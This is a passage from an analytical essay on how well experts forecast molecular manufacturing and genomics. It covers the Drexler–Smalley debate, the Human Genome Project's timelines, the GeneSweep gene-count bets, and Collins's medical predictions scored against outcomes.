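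In the last letter, Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. A reaction requires many atoms to move together along a particular path, and a robot arm controls only a few of their motions. He had seen no convincing argument that reliable reactions would be "anything but a very, very short list".

This was Smalley's best objection, and the new experiments test it. When Blue and colleagues pressed a carbon pair against bare silicon, the pair stayed only 54% of the time, and in many other trials the tool pulled out a silicon atom. Calculations were little help in predicting the result, because the bond meant to break and the new bond meant to hold differed in strength by less than 1%. So Smalley was right that such reactions are hard to control. But Drexler had written in 2003 that if one set of conditions gives the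 wrong product, the chemist should choose another, and this worked. The team replaced a germanium atom in the tool with carbon and shortened the tool's legs, and the new version removed a silicon atom every time. Cowie and colleagues raised the success rate for placing carbon to 93% by covering the silicon with hydrogen and clearing only the two spots where the carbon was to bond.

Stickiness is therefore not a fundamental barrier, at least for these reactions. But the list of reliable reactions is still very short, and a factory would need many more, so Smalley may still be right about the range of things mechanosynthesis can make.

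In *Toward closure* (2003), a second open letter, Drexler argued that Smalley was inconsistent because he had endorsed building things one atom at a time in 1999, rejected it in 2001 and apparently endorsed it again in 2003. Drexler, who himself underestimated how long assemblers would take, had ended the first letter with Smalley's own remark that scientists who call something possible probably underestimate how long it will take, while those who call it impossible are probably wrong.

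### Two official reviews

The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed nanotechnology for the British government in 2004. They reported finding nothing in peer-reviewed journals to suggest that molecular assemblers were possible, and no sign that mainstream scientists or companies wanted to develop them. Open Philanthropy later found that only two pages of the report discussed assemblers. Those pages cited the letters between Drexler and Smalley, a paper by Drexler and Chris Phoenix, and the opinion of the Harvard chemist George Whitesides. The report fairly described how little research existed, but it did not show that assemblers could not work.

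The American review went deeper, because Congress had asked for a judgement on feasibility. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of *A Matter of Size*, followed a 2005 workshop with experts. It identified no specific error in Drexler's calculations but did not rely on them, because many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated in a laboratory. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict which reactions molecular manufacturing systems would manage, what their error rates, speed and energy efficiency would be, or which line of research would be best.

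The committee compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket and to studies of space elevators. Tsiolkovsky was right, but the first satellite launched 54 years later, and nobody has built a space elevator. The comparison left open whether molecular manufacturing would work, and the committee gave neither a probability nor a date, so forecasters of every kind could keep their existing views. The committee did recommend funding researchers who could link the theory to experiments, which is roughly what CBN's researchers have since done.

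### Difficulty, money or a missing path

Jones and the physicist Philip Moriarty think the main reason for the delay is that the science is hard. Moriarty, who moves atoms with scanning probes, listed unsolved problems in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Philip Moriarty on September 3, 2014*. Researchers could not build larger objects, produce them quickly, correct errors, see what they were building or fully control the chemistry of surfaces. They also did not know enough about the end of the microscope's tip. He thought molecular manufacturing was probably feasible for a narrow range of materials, with silicon more promising than diamond. Jones argued that much ordinary nanoscience bears directly on Drexler's proposals, so molecular manufacturing had received more relevant research than its advocates admitted.

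If Jones and Moriarty are right, the forecasters misjudged their own subject, and even their conditional forecasts look bad. In 2015, for example, Drexler suggested that a well-run effort might produce a desktop factory within ten years.

Drexler says molecular assemblers did not arrive because nobody organised the work. He wrote to Smalley in 2003 that "a collection of uncoordinated science projects" could never achieve molecular manufacturing, because the parts had to be designed to work together. The US government had set up the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, but according to the National Research Council, it coordinated federal research and had no grants of its own to give scientists. The 2015 federal budget provided more than $1.5 billion for nanotechnology under the initiative, but Open Philanthropy found no focused effort towards molecular manufacturing that year. According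 to The New Atlantis (2004), politicians thought they were investing in Drexler's vision, while the field's advocates had much more modest products in mind.

Some of Drexler's allies see this as a takeover. J. Storrs Hall, who had been on the *Wired* panel, later argued in the book *Where Is My Flying Car?* that established researchers captured the money and shut out the original idea. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, says Smalley dismissed assemblers because he feared alarm about their dangers would threaten government funding. Smalley did believe that such talk put public support at risk, and he directed a $33 million nanotechnology centre at Rice University, according to MIT Technology Review. Both he and Drexler had something to gain from the positions they took.

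The lack of money would excuse forecasts that were conditional on a funded programme. It is a weaker excuse for people who named a year without conditions, because they also had to predict whether the money would come. It also doesn't explain why so few other governments and companies paid for the work. If the odds had looked good, some of them should have wanted to build assemblers before the Americans did. Their reluctance suggests that most experts they consulted thought the goal was too distant or too doubtful.

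Drexler argued in the 1980s that it hardly mattered who funded the research. Protein designers, chemists and microscope builders were all approaching assemblers from different directions, and he expected competition to drive progress because each advance would bring its own rewards. In a 2003 letter, he still listed five fields whose ordinary research counted as progress towards molecular manufacturing. But this is hard to reconcile with his claim in the same letter that uncoordinated projects could never reach the goal. If many independent routes made success almost inevitable, the lack of a single programme should not have prevented it.

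The argument from many routes also assumes that they fail independently. If five routes each have a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83%. But if all five must then get through the same difficult step, such as getting from soft machines to hard ones, and that step has a 30% chance of success, the overall chance falls to 25%.

The available rewards drew researchers toward goals other than molecular assemblers. Protein designers could use their skills to make medicines and industrial enzymes, which work well in water, and had no commercial reason to make their molecules stiff and dry. Physicists who learned to remove single hydrogen atoms from silicon used the method to make single-atom transistors and parts for quantum computers. Drexler himself told Open Philanthropy in 2015 that early versions of his molecular printer would probably matter less than work in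 synthetic biology, the redesign of living cells, so investors who agreed with him had reason to fund that work instead.

On this account, the forecasters misjudged the economics, where their knowledge of physics gave them little advantage. Even if they were right about every reaction, they could still have been wrong to call assemblers almost inevitable.

CBN offers the best test so far of the three explanations, because it is the kind of focused programme that Drexler said was missing. Barrera and colleagues were sixty people at one company. They overcame one of the obstacles on Moriarty's list, the unknown atoms at the end of the tip, using silicon, the material he had favoured. This suggests that a lack of money and organisation had held back this part of the work, although nobody can say whether the same team would have succeeded in 1995. Moriarty's optimistic guess in 2014 was that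 researchers might build small three-dimensional objects atom by atom in about 30 years. The four-carbon chains suggest that this guess was reasonable, and perhaps slightly cautious.

The next few years should provide more evidence about why assemblers did not arrive. If the science is the main obstacle, the company's list of reliable reactions will stop growing, or its error rates will level off well above what a factory can tolerate, however much its backers spend. If money was the obstacle, steady funding should bring more reactions, longer sequences and operation at higher temperatures, and then tools that reload themselves. If the development path is the problem, the experiments may keep improving while the company still depends on its backers, or the company may find a profitable product in electronics and stop there.

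For now, the lack of a path to assemblers best explains why they did not arrive. It accounts for why protein design and atomic-scale electronics succeeded during decades when almost nobody tried to build an assembler, and it helps explain why funding never came. The difficulty of the science may turn out to matter more, because no team has come close to the speed and reliability that Drexler's factories would need.

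## What genome scientists predicted about sequencing and the number of genes

Drexler blamed the absence of molecular assemblers on the lack of an organised programme. Human geneticists had such a programme in the Human Genome Project, which had a budget, a deadline and written goals, and finished two years early for about the planned cost. One of its leaders then predicted that the price of sequencing would fall far more slowly than it did. When human geneticists bet on how many genes the sequence would contain, every bet was too high.

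### Fifteen years and $3 billion

The National Research Council's committee had requested $200 million a year, which comes to $3 billion over 15 years, and both figures went into the official plan. Work began on October 1, 1990, and the sequence was due in 2005 (Collins 1999, *Shattuck Lecture*).

In autumn 1998 the project's leaders brought the completion date forward to 2003. The following March they added an earlier target, a "working draft" of at least 90% of the sequence by spring 2000. The project announced the draft at the White House on June 26, 2000, a few days after spring ended. In *Has the revolution arrived?*, Collins (2010) admits he was "somewhat embarrassed" that day because much analysis remained and the scientific paper was still eight months off. In April 2003 the project announced an "essentially complete" sequence. Ledbetter and Utz, in *Gene Sweepstakes (GeneSweep)*,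 a history published by the US genome institute, put the worldwide cost at roughly $3 billion.

The 2003 sequence was only "essentially" complete. About 8% of the genome was still missing, mostly repetitive DNA that the machines of the time could not read. The international Telomere-to-Telomere consortium filled the gaps in 2022, apart from the Y chromosome, which followed a year later. Collins had promised "the complete DNA sequence", so a strict scorer could say that the 2005 date was 17 years too early. That seems harsh, because the missing parts contained few genes and the 2003 sequence met the standards Collins had set in 1999 for the finished product: 99.99% accurate, assembled into long pieces, affordable, and free to everyone within a day.

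After eight years of work, the genome project's planners moved its completion date two years closer as they learned that the job was easier than they had expected. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's dates, by contrast, slipped by about a year for every year that passed.

They could learn this because they could measure how much of the genome they had sequenced. In March 1999, after more than eight years, the laboratories had 15% of the sequence in a finished or nearly finished state. The insiders knew the rest would go faster, because until 1996 most of the work had gone into maps, better technology and the genomes of simpler organisms, and full-scale sequencing of human DNA was only just starting. Their view was much more accurate than a simple extrapolation from the first 15%, which would have put completion in late 2046.

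Genome scientists could also check their progress against earlier targets. One was a genetic map, a set of landmarks for following a disease gene through a family. An international team published it a year early, with four to six times the detail that the 1990 goals required. Other teams tested the methods on increasingly large genomes, sequencing yeast, with 12 million letters, and then a roundworm, with about 100 million, before anyone attempted the three billion letters of human DNA. When Drexler gave his fifteen-year estimate for molecular manufacturing, nobody had finished the first of its stages.

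Two US government agencies, the Wellcome Trust in Britain and other partners abroad funded the project throughout. While the project was drawing up its 1998 plan, two companies announced that they would sequence much of the genome themselves. Collins attributed the new date to better technology, early success with the maps and demand for the data, but competition from the companies probably helped too. According to California Healthline's *Human Genome Rivalry Stirs Among Public, Private Teams*, Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, had no doubt that the world got the sequence much sooner because Craig Venter, the head of the company Celera, joined the race.

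Most geneticists had thought Celera's method too difficult for human DNA. The public project first sorted the genome into large, ordered pieces and then sequenced each piece. Celera broke up the whole genome at once and used computers to reassemble the fragments from their overlaps. Science News' *Human Genome Work Reaches Milestone* reports that sceptics expected the many repeated sequences to make this reassembly fail, and that Venter's team proved them wrong in June 2000. This was not an entirely clean test of the method, because Celera could freely use the public data, which Collins had predicted private teams would need to anchor their sequences. Still, these insiders had been too pessimistic about a rival technique in their own field.

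The 2005 date was a plan as well as a forecast. The people who announced it controlled the budget, could move staff onto whatever was running late, and had some say over what counted as finished. A forecaster who only watches a technology has none of these advantages, so the project's success is weak evidence that insiders can predict when developments they do not control will happen.

### The $1,000 genome

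Around the time of the draft, Collins also made predictions for each decade up to 2040, including that sequencing a person's complete genome would cost less than $1,000 by 2030. Twenty years later, the biotechnology magazine GEN reviewed the list and noted that Illumina, which makes sequencing machines, claimed to have reached that price in 2014.

Collins had allowed about 30 years for something that took about 14. Kott and Perconti would have marked the forecast right, but Fye and colleagues, whose 30% margin allowed only dates between 2021 and 2039, would have marked it wrong. The stricter rule is better here, because a health service that planned around 2030 would have started preparing much too late.

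The forecast failed because the technology changed. The Human Genome Project's machines read each fragment of DNA in its own thin tube, and a large machine had about a hundred tubes. Illumina's machines fix many millions of fragments to a glass surface. They add one chemical letter to every fragment at once, photograph the surface to see which letter each fragment took up, and repeat. A single run produces far more sequence for similar labour. Molly He, who once worked at Illumina and now runs a rival company, told GEN that this parallel reading had raised the output of a run by orders of magnitude, and that cheaper chemicals had also cut costs.

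Collins reported in 2010 that the cost of sequencing had fallen about 14,000-fold between 1999 and 2009, which means it halved about every nine months. Computer chips that double in performance every two years improve only 32-fold in a decade. Projecting the steady improvement of the older sequencing machines could not have predicted a 14,000-fold drop.

In the same article Collins made a new forecast, that the price would fall below $1,000 "in the next three to five years", meaning 2013 to 2015, and this was right. It was a much easier forecast, since the new machines were already on sale and the genome institute had been funding research programmes named after the $100,000 and $1,000 genome. But Collins deserves credit for dropping a date that the evidence no longer supported.

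Sequencing prices kept falling. In 2020 the sequencing company MGI announced a machine that could sequence a genome for $100, at least for some users. GEN wrote that a $10 genome by 2030 was easy to anticipate.

Eric Green, who later ran the genome institute, told GEN that the project's success had encouraged geneticists to use bold predictions for inspiration. Drexler had defended ambitious goals for the same reason. The genome project's prediction turned out to be too cautious, so wanting to inspire people does not always lead forecasters to predict dates that are too early.

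### The gene pool

Planners could estimate how long sequencing would take by dividing the known length of the genome by the speed of their machines. The schedule did not depend on the number of genes, which nobody could look up and which a bigger budget would not change.

The project's 1990 plan referred to "the estimated 100,000 human genes" (quoted in Salzberg 2018, *Open questions*). In 1992 Bernadine Healy, the director of the National Institutes of Health, told Congress that there were well over 100,000. By 1999 Collins was writing of "80,000 or so", without indicating that the figure was in doubt.

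In May 2000 Ewan Birney, a British specialist in analysing DNA by computer, went round a meeting at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York and got most of the people there to bet on the number. Birney called the pool GeneSweep. Choi (2003), in *Who'll sweep the Gene Sweepstake?*, sets out the rules:

- Each person could make one bet a year, by hand, in a notebook kept at the laboratory.
- A bet cost $1 in 2000, $5 in 2001 and $20 from 2002, since later bettors would know more.
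- Only genes that carry instructions for making a protein counted.
- The closest number would win, and the organisers would choose the winner in 2003.

Published figures for the pool conflict, mostly because reporters counted at different times. In April 2003 Choi gave 165 bets, ranging from 27,462 to 153,478 with a mean of 61,170. Those figures almost certainly date from the pool's first days, because Progress Educational Trust's *Scientists place bets on human genes* gave the same range in May 2000. Foresight Institute's *Gene Scientists bet on size of Human Genome*, summarising a *New York Times* article from later that month, gives 228 bets, a mean of 62,598 and a high of 200,000. By the end there were more than 460 bets. The pool's bookkeeper remembered a non-scientist who bet 300,000 "just for the hell of it", but the highest serious bets were somewhat above 200,000.

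The mean of about 62,000 therefore describes the early bets. CBS News' *Human Gene Count Revised* reports an average of about 66,000 for bets placed before the project published its own estimate in 2001, and about 44,000 for later bets. Genetics Unzipped's *Where have all the genes gone?* puts the overall average at around 60,000. These averages are consistent if about three-quarters of the bets came before the 2001 estimate, and Choi was told that most people bet in 2000.

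When the pool closed, Birney's gene database, Ensembl, listed 24,847 genes, fewer than anyone had bet. Lee Rowen, who sequenced DNA at the Institute for Systems Biology in Seattle, won half of the $1,200 prize with the lowest bet, 25,947.

Few experts believed that 24,847 was final. Birney thought that about 3,000 of the genes might be pseudogenes, which are broken copies of genes. He had wanted to extend the contest by five years, but the rules required a winner in 2003. Rowen would have won even with the extension, because later counts were lower still. The genome project's 2004 estimate was 20,000 to 25,000, and in June 2026 the reference catalogue GENCODE listed 19,442.

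The exact number of human protein-coding genes is still uncertain. Maquedano, Cerdán-Vélez and Tress (2025) compared three major catalogues in *The state of the human coding gene catalogues* and found 19,268 genes in all of them and another 2,603 in only one or two. They suspect that as many as 3,000 of the total are not protein-coding genes. The average early bet was about three times too high whichever total is used.

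### Where the high numbers came from

Most estimates started with something easier to count than genes and then converted it. Dunham (2000), in *The Gene Guessing Game*, reviewed the calculations while the pool was open. Several are simple enough to repeat:

| What researchers started from | Calculation | Estimated genes |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the genome and of a typical gene | 3 billion ÷ 30,000 | 100,000 |
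| The same, but with genes filling only 32.4% of the DNA | 3 billion × 0.324 ÷ 28,000 | 35,000 |
| Chemical markers near the start of many genes | 45,000 ÷ 0.56 | 80,000 |
| A company's count of the same markers | 75,000 ÷ 0.53 | 140,000 |
| Matches between pufferfish and human DNA | 42,066 ÷ 0.424 × 0.89 ÷ (2.58 to 3.18) | 28,000–34,000 |

The estimate of 100,000 genes assumed that genes lie end to end with nothing between them. *Facts and Myths Concerning the Historical Estimates of the Number of Genes* (2007), a post on the biochemist Larry Moran's blog Sandwalk, traces it to a rough calculation by the Nobel laureate Walter Gilbert. Dunham could not establish how it became the standard figure, but found a clue in a popular textbook. The fourth edition gave 20,000 to 40,000 genes as the probable range and 100,000 as the maximum, while the fifth gave 100,000 as the estimate.

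The estimate of 80,000 genes came from counting CpG islands, short stretches of DNA with an unusual chemical make-up. Researchers estimated that there were 45,000 islands and that 56% of genes had one. But some islands belong to pseudogenes or repeated sequences, and some genes have more than one island, so this method can easily overestimate the number of genes.

A popular alternative was to collect fragments of the RNA copies that cells make from their genes, and to group the fragments that seemed to come from the same gene. Researchers could then estimate the total number of genes much as ecologists estimate a fish population, by marking some fish and seeing how many turn up in the next catch. Suppose researchers have 1,000 known genes and 40,000 groups of fragments, and 1,000 of the groups match the known genes. The known genes then account for one group in forty, so there should be about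 40,000 genes. If contamination adds 40,000 junk groups that match no known gene, the known genes account for only one group in eighty, and the estimate doubles to 80,000.

The estimates depended heavily on how carefully each team cleaned its data and how it handled several groups of fragments from one gene. In the same issue of *Nature Genetics*, one team estimated 120,000 genes from such fragments and another estimated 35,000. Collins's 1999 lecture contained a clue that the expected total of 80,000 genes was wrong. Researchers had already placed more than 38,000 gene tags on their map, which looked like about half of the total but was nearly twice the actual number of genes.

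Commercial interest may have helped keep gene estimates high. The estimate of 140,000 came from Incyte Genomics, which sold genetic data. Collins, who bet on 48,011 genes, complained that genomics companies inflated their counts to boast that "My list is bigger than your list".

### Why 460 bets did not help

Averaging many guesses cancels out errors that point in different directions. If the bets had scattered around the truth with a typical error of 30,000 genes, averaging 228 of them would have cut the error to about 2,000. But the mean bet missed the official count by nearly 38,000.

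The bettors had made the same mistakes. They had read the same textbooks, and their methods tended to overcount, because they could count fragments of one gene as several genes and include dead copies. They also shared the intuition that humans must have more genes than simpler animals. When the roundworm, which has about a thousand cells, turned out to have some 19,000 genes, the general reaction, as Birney recalled it, was "We've got to have more than a worm!"

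Extra forecasters add little information when their errors are correlated. If the correlation between any two bettors' errors is 0.5, 228 bets are only about as informative as two independent ones.

The pool was also an imperfect record of what people believed. Only the closest bet won, so a player could gain by choosing a number that nobody else had picked, even if another seemed more likely. Players couldn't trade their bets as the evidence changed, as they could in a prediction market. But the bets resembled the published estimates, and Birney and Collins, who had good reason to take the question seriously, both bet on about twice the actual number.

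Moran disputes the story that experts were astonished by the low gene count. He points out that good arguments for fewer than 40,000 genes had existed since the 1960s. One was that if each gene has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful mutation per generation, a genome with 100,000 genes would gain an average of one harmful mutation every generation, which geneticists thought was more than a species could tolerate. After allowing for mutations that do harm only when a person inherits two copies, they estimated about 30,000 genes. Early measurements of RNA suggested similar numbers.

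By the summer of 2000, newer evidence pointed the same way. Dunham, who had helped to sequence chromosome 22, searched it again with better data and found only 17 genes missed the first time. Combining his results with those for chromosome 21, he estimated that the whole genome had 30,000 to 39,000 genes, and told readers to put $5 on 40,000 for him. On the day of the White House announcement, Richard Durbin of the Sanger Centre, where much of the British sequencing took place, said that computer predictions could take the total to 115,000 but that he expected it to be closer to the 38,000 already confirmed (Walgate, *How many human genes?*).

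Moran is right that the information was available, and that anyone who now says all the experts expected 100,000 is exaggerating. The pool contained many bets between 40,000 and 50,000 and some below 40,000. The evidence already in print makes the average bet look worse as a forecast, since the bettors could have used it to do better. But even the lower estimates were mostly too high. Dunham's range was one and a half to two times today's count, and Progress Educational Trust reported that only a handful of people had bet on fewer than 30,000.

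Several of that handful were connected to Genoscope, a French laboratory that had sequenced much of the pufferfish genome. Hugues Roest Crollius presented Genoscope's estimate at the meeting where the pool began, and Birney remembered thinking, "This guy's mad!" Roest Crollius bet about 27,000. His colleague Olivier Jaillon bet 26,500 and shared the prize. Rowen was working with Genoscope's director, Jean Weissenbach, and gives him some credit for her bet.

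Rowen also drew on her own lab work. Her team had struggled for a long time with a single gene about 1.8 million letters long. She began looking for other giant genes, found that the average gene was bigger than people thought, and concluded that there must be fewer of them. This insider knowledge was especially useful because it bore directly on the number of genes. Most of the other bettors were insiders too, but they had not worked on that gene.

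Birney later blamed the high bets on a lack of data, which leaves scientists with "gossip and speculation". That explains the 1990 figure of 100,000 genes better than it explains the bets. In February 2001 the genome project published an estimate of 30,000 to 40,000 genes, based on the draft sequence. People who bet after that, at $5 or $20 a bet, still chose about 44,000 on average, which was above the top of the range, though a few very high bets may have raised the mean.

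## What genome scientists predicted for medicine in 2010 and 2020

The leaders of the Human Genome Project could measure how much DNA they had sequenced and move staff to whatever was running late. They had no such control over medicine, which depended on how genes cause common illnesses and on what doctors and insurers would accept. Between 1999 and 2003, Francis Collins nevertheless published several forecasts of how doctors would use DNA in 2010 and 2020. He later said that his predictions for 2010 had come true, but two prominent critics looked at much the same record and said his vision had failed.

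### A patient in 2010

Collins (1999), in *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project*, described a visit to the doctor in 2010. The imaginary patient, John, is 23, has high cholesterol and has smoked a pack of cigarettes a day for six years. His father died at 48, and heart attacks run in that side of the family. John gives a swab of cells from his cheek and takes 15 genetic tests for illnesses that doctors know how to prevent. He turns down ten more for illnesses that they don't. A week later he learns that five of his risks are far from average:

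| Illness | John's risk compared with the average | John's lifetime risk |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer | 0.4 times | 7% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.3 times | 10% |
| Coronary artery disease | 2.5 times | 70% |
| Colon cancer | 4 times | 23% |
| Lung cancer | 6 times | 40% |

John's doctor uses his DNA to choose drugs that bring his cholesterol and his heart risk down to normal. John plans a colonoscopy every year from age 45 and decides to give up smoking because of the lung cancer result.

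In the story, the tests are useful because their results are extreme. The average lifetime risk of lung cancer is about 7%, so anyone would want to know if theirs was 40%. Each result also depends on no more than three genes, some of which Collins made up.

Collins called the case hypothetical and gave no probability. He said in advance that the law would have to protect people against misuse of their genetic data and that doctors would have to learn some genetics. Most primary-care doctors at the time had never had even an hour of formal teaching in the subject. These conditions don't excuse the forecast, though, because better laws and teaching would not have given John's doctor tests as powerful as those in the story.

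### The slide and the article

Around 2000, Collins put six shorter predictions for 2010 on a slide. He reprinted them in *Nature* in April 2010 and said the wording was verbatim. Two months later, in *Perspectives on the Human Genome Project* (2010), a talk to science writers, he showed a slightly different list. It had "reasonably effective" laws on discrimination and privacy where the *Nature* list had a ban on genetic discrimination, so at least one of the lists must differ from the original slide.

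Collins and McKusick (2001), in *Implications of the Human Genome Project for Medical Science*, told doctors that genetic prediction of disease and of drug response would become mainstream "in the next decade or so". Collins and colleagues gave firmer dates in the version they wrote for the genome institute's website. They predicted that tests for many common conditions would likely be available by 2010. By 2020, they expected, testing how a patient would respond would be standard practice for many drugs, and every tumour would probably get a molecular fingerprint, a list of the genes that had gone wrong in it, which doctors would use to choose the treatment.

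The table below scores these predictions, leaving gene therapy and new gene-based drugs aside.

| Prediction | Due | At the due date | Since then | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1999 lecture:** tests reveal large differences in risk for common illnesses | 2010 | Tests on sale, but mostly weak | Still weak in 2025 | Not met |
| Doctors use DNA to choose drugs that make heart risk normal | 2010 | Doctors relied on cholesterol, age and blood pressure | Genetic scores add very little to these | Not met |
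| Genetic results change people's habits | 2010 | No good evidence | An analysis of 18 studies found no support | Not met |
| **Slide:** predictive tests available for a dozen conditions | 2010 | Dozens on sale | More on sale | Met |
| Ways to reduce risk available for several of these | 2010 | Yes, as for inherited breast and colon cancer | Still so | Met |
| Many primary-care doctors begin to practise genetic medicine | 2010 | Most patients had noticed no effect | Many doctors still uneasy with results in 2021 | Not met |
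| Embryo testing before pregnancy widely available and fiercely debated | 2010 | Yes | Still so | Met |
| US ban on genetic discrimination | 2010 | Law signed in 2008 | In force, but does not cover life insurance | Met |
| Access still unequal | 2010 | Yes | Still so | Met |
| **2001 article:** first genes found for some of the commonest illnesses | about 2006–2008 | Found from 2005 onwards | Hundreds more found | Met |
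| Predictive tests available for many common conditions | 2010 | On sale, but mostly weak | Still weak in 2025 | Partly met |
| Drug-response testing standard for many drugs | 2020 | "Relatively rare" | Doctors still write most prescriptions without it | Not met |
| Every tumour fingerprinted and treated accordingly | 2020 | Routine for some cancers | Still far from every tumour | Partly met |

Five of the six predictions on the slide came true. The exception is the prediction that primary care doctors would begin to practise genetic medicine. Collins admitted in the same *Nature* article that the genome project had "not yet directly affected the health care of most individuals", which suggests that not many family doctors had started. A lenient scorer could still count the prediction as true, because doctors only had to "begin". In 2021 Laura Hercher, who directs research in human genetics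 at Sarah Lawrence College, told GEN that medicine was still well short of the goal. Doctors reported being uncomfortable interpreting genetic results, and the United States had fewer than 5,000 genetic counsellors.

The prediction about tumours was the most accurate of those for 2020. The oncologist Jesse Salk told GEN that doctors routinely looked for particular faults in colon, lung and breast cancers and picked drugs to match. Salk thought Collins had been more accurate than he probably realised, though the vision had "not been fully realized". A prediction about "every tumor" was always going to be hard to satisfy, since surgeons cut out most small skin cancers without anyone sequencing them. Collins may have had doubts himself, since in 2003 he gave the same forecast "the next two decades", which moved the date from 2020 to 2023.

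Drug-response testing is a different kind of failure, because researchers did much of what Collins expected, but he did not predict how slowly hospitals would adopt the tests. By 2010 researchers could accurately predict the response to more than a dozen drugs. One was Plavix, which prevents blood clots but does not work for about 30% of Americans, many of whom carry variants of a gene needed to activate it. The tests were fairly cheap, but Mary Relling of St. Jude Children's Research Hospital told GEN that doctors often didn't know how to act on a result and that insurers didn't always pay. The tests also work best when the result is already on file, so somebody has to order them before the patient needs the drug.

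### What counts as available

Collins wrote in 2010 that all six predictions on the slide had come true, "with some caveats". In *A genome story*, an anniversary piece for Scientific American's blog network, he said that he had gone "out on a limb" with the predictions about tests, prevention and embryos, and that essentially all of them had come true. HealthDay's *Human genome turns 10* also reported that most of the list had come true, citing the tests for inherited breast and colon cancer. These tests are poor evidence of foresight because, as Collins and colleagues had mentioned, both were already available when they made their forecast.

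Whether this forecast came true depends on whether "available" means that patients could buy the tests or that doctors could rely on them. By 2010 anyone with a few hundred dollars could buy a gene scan from companies such as 23andMe and get risk estimates for many diseases. Collins bought scans from three companies, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Fast machines, genes and the future of medicine* (2010). All three reported a raised risk of diabetes, and he eventually lost 11 kilograms. But he also wrote that many of the scans' predictions had limited clinical validity and usefulness.

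Collins had used stricter wording in Global Agenda (2003), where he expected "validated" tests for as many as a dozen "common conditions" by 2010. "As many as" allowed for fewer than a dozen, but "validated" and "common" would have made a correct forecast wrong. In 2010 doctors had validated tests mainly for people with rare, powerful mutations, and very few for the ordinary forms of diabetes, heart disease or cancer.

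The other predictions on the slide were also easy to satisfy. *The efficacy of predicting gene prediction* (2010), a blog post that went through the list, noted that the ways to reduce the risk of obesity or diabetes were diet and exercise, which doctors had recommended for decades. Embryo testing owed little to the genome project, and predicting that rich people would get better medicine than poor people took no special insight.

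Joyner and Paneth (2019), two American medical researchers, judged Collins by the 1999 lecture instead. The lecture included a diagram of the steps from finding a gene to preventing or treating a disease, and they argued that the genome project had failed to deliver the expected benefits at each step. They especially criticized John's lung cancer test. Nobody had found a gene that raised the risk of lung cancer sixfold, whereas smoking raises it 20 to 100 times, so John already had a much better reason to quit. They also cited an analysis of 18 studies, which is much better evidence than Collins's own weight loss, and it did not support the idea that people change their habits when they learn their genetic risks.

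Joyner and Paneth are right about John, but some of their other complaints are less fair. They counted new drugs and gene therapy as failures, although the diagram had no dates and Collins had said these treatments would generally need "many more years of intensive research". They also complained that the project had not raised life expectancy, which he had not promised for 2010 or 2020. But they also quote his prediction in 2000 that "a complete transformation in therapeutic medicine" would come in perhaps another 15 or 20 years, and there was no sign of one when they wrote.

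Collins counted a prediction as true once people could buy the product, while his critics wanted to see better health. Both sides also had budgets in mind. By 2010 Collins was running the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, and Joyner and Paneth wanted more of its money to go to problems such as obesity and opioid addiction. The critics' standard is closer to how a doctor would have understood the 1999 lecture, which was about changes in everyday practice.

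Collins was more modest in interviews. In Reuters' *Ten years on, genomic revolution only just starting*, he called the predictions made in 2000 "probably a bit overblown". He often cited a rule that people overestimate a new technology's effects in the short term and underestimate them in the long term. Even if this is true, nobody can use it to test a forecast unless the forecaster says when the long term begins. In 2000 Collins had predicted that treatment would be transformed in 15 or 20 years. In 2010 he told Reuters that a "virtual revolution in medicine" would come in the next 10 or 20 years.

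### Hundreds of genes instead of ten

Collins and colleagues wrote that researchers expected five to ten genes, "and perhaps more", to be involved in diabetes. They also correctly expected researchers to begin finding genes for common illnesses within five to seven years. In 2005 researchers began using genome-wide association studies, which compare the DNA of people with and without a disease at hundreds of thousands of points. That year they found a variant with a large effect on macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. The first such studies of type 2 diabetes followed in 2007.

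By 2015 researchers had linked nearly 80 places in the genome to type 2 diabetes. *Genetic drivers of heterogeneity in type 2 diabetes pathophysiology* (Suzuki, Hatzikotoulas and colleagues, 2024) raised the total to 611 places, containing 1,289 separate signals, using data on more than 2.5 million people. Collins is one of the paper's several hundred authors. Type 2 diabetes is polygenic, meaning that many variants influence it, most of them only very slightly.

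Most of the variants at the newly found places in the genome multiply the odds of diabetes by less than 1.05. If someone otherwise has a 10% chance of getting the disease, a variant that multiplies the odds by 1.05 raises it to about 10.4%, a difference too small for any doctor to change a patient's treatment.

Doctors can add up the effects of many variants into a polygenic risk score, but most people score near the average because the variants they carry partly offset the ones they lack. Suppose that 1,000 variants each multiply the odds of a disease by 1.05 and that each person has a 50% chance of carrying each one. Nearly everyone will carry close to 500, just as 1,000 coin tosses nearly always give close to 500 heads. About one person in seven will carry more than 516, and carrying 516 instead of 500 only roughly doubles the odds.

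Screening specialists judge such a test by the share of future patients it picks out when it also wrongly picks out 5% of the people who will stay well. Choosing people at random would find 5% of future patients, and a good screening test finds about 80%. The next table gives this share for three imaginary, fairly rare diseases. Each person again has an even chance of carrying each variant, and the test measures every effect perfectly.

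| What causes the inherited risk | Future patients found |
|---|---|
| 10 variants, each multiplying the odds by 1.2 | 9% |
| 1,000 variants, each multiplying the odds by 1.05 | 19% |
| 10 variants, each multiplying the odds by 5 | 74% |

The usefulness of a genetic test depends more on the size of the genes' effects than on the number of genes. Collins and colleagues wrote that each of their five to ten diabetes genes would increase the risk only "slightly", which is close to the first row. So even if they had been right about the number, a test would have been nearly useless. John's tests needed effects about as large as those in the last row. A reader in 2001 could have done this calculation and doubted the forecast.

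Real scores do worse than the perfect test in the second row, because researchers have to estimate thousands of tiny effects and miss many others. Hingorani, Gratton and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of polygenic risk scores in screening, prediction, and risk stratification*, analysed 926 scores for 310 diseases. The median score found 11% of future patients. A 50-year-old at average risk has a 5% chance of developing heart disease in the next ten years, and one with a positive result has about an 11% chance. By comparison, John's result had raised his lifetime risk from 28% to 70%.

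Supporters of the scores reply that doctors should combine them with ordinary measures such as blood pressure. Hingorani and colleagues tested this with data from an earlier study. The ordinary measures alone identified 60% of the people who later had heart disease or a stroke, and adding a genetic score raised the share to 61%. Doctors would have to test about 5,900 people to prevent one more heart attack or stroke.

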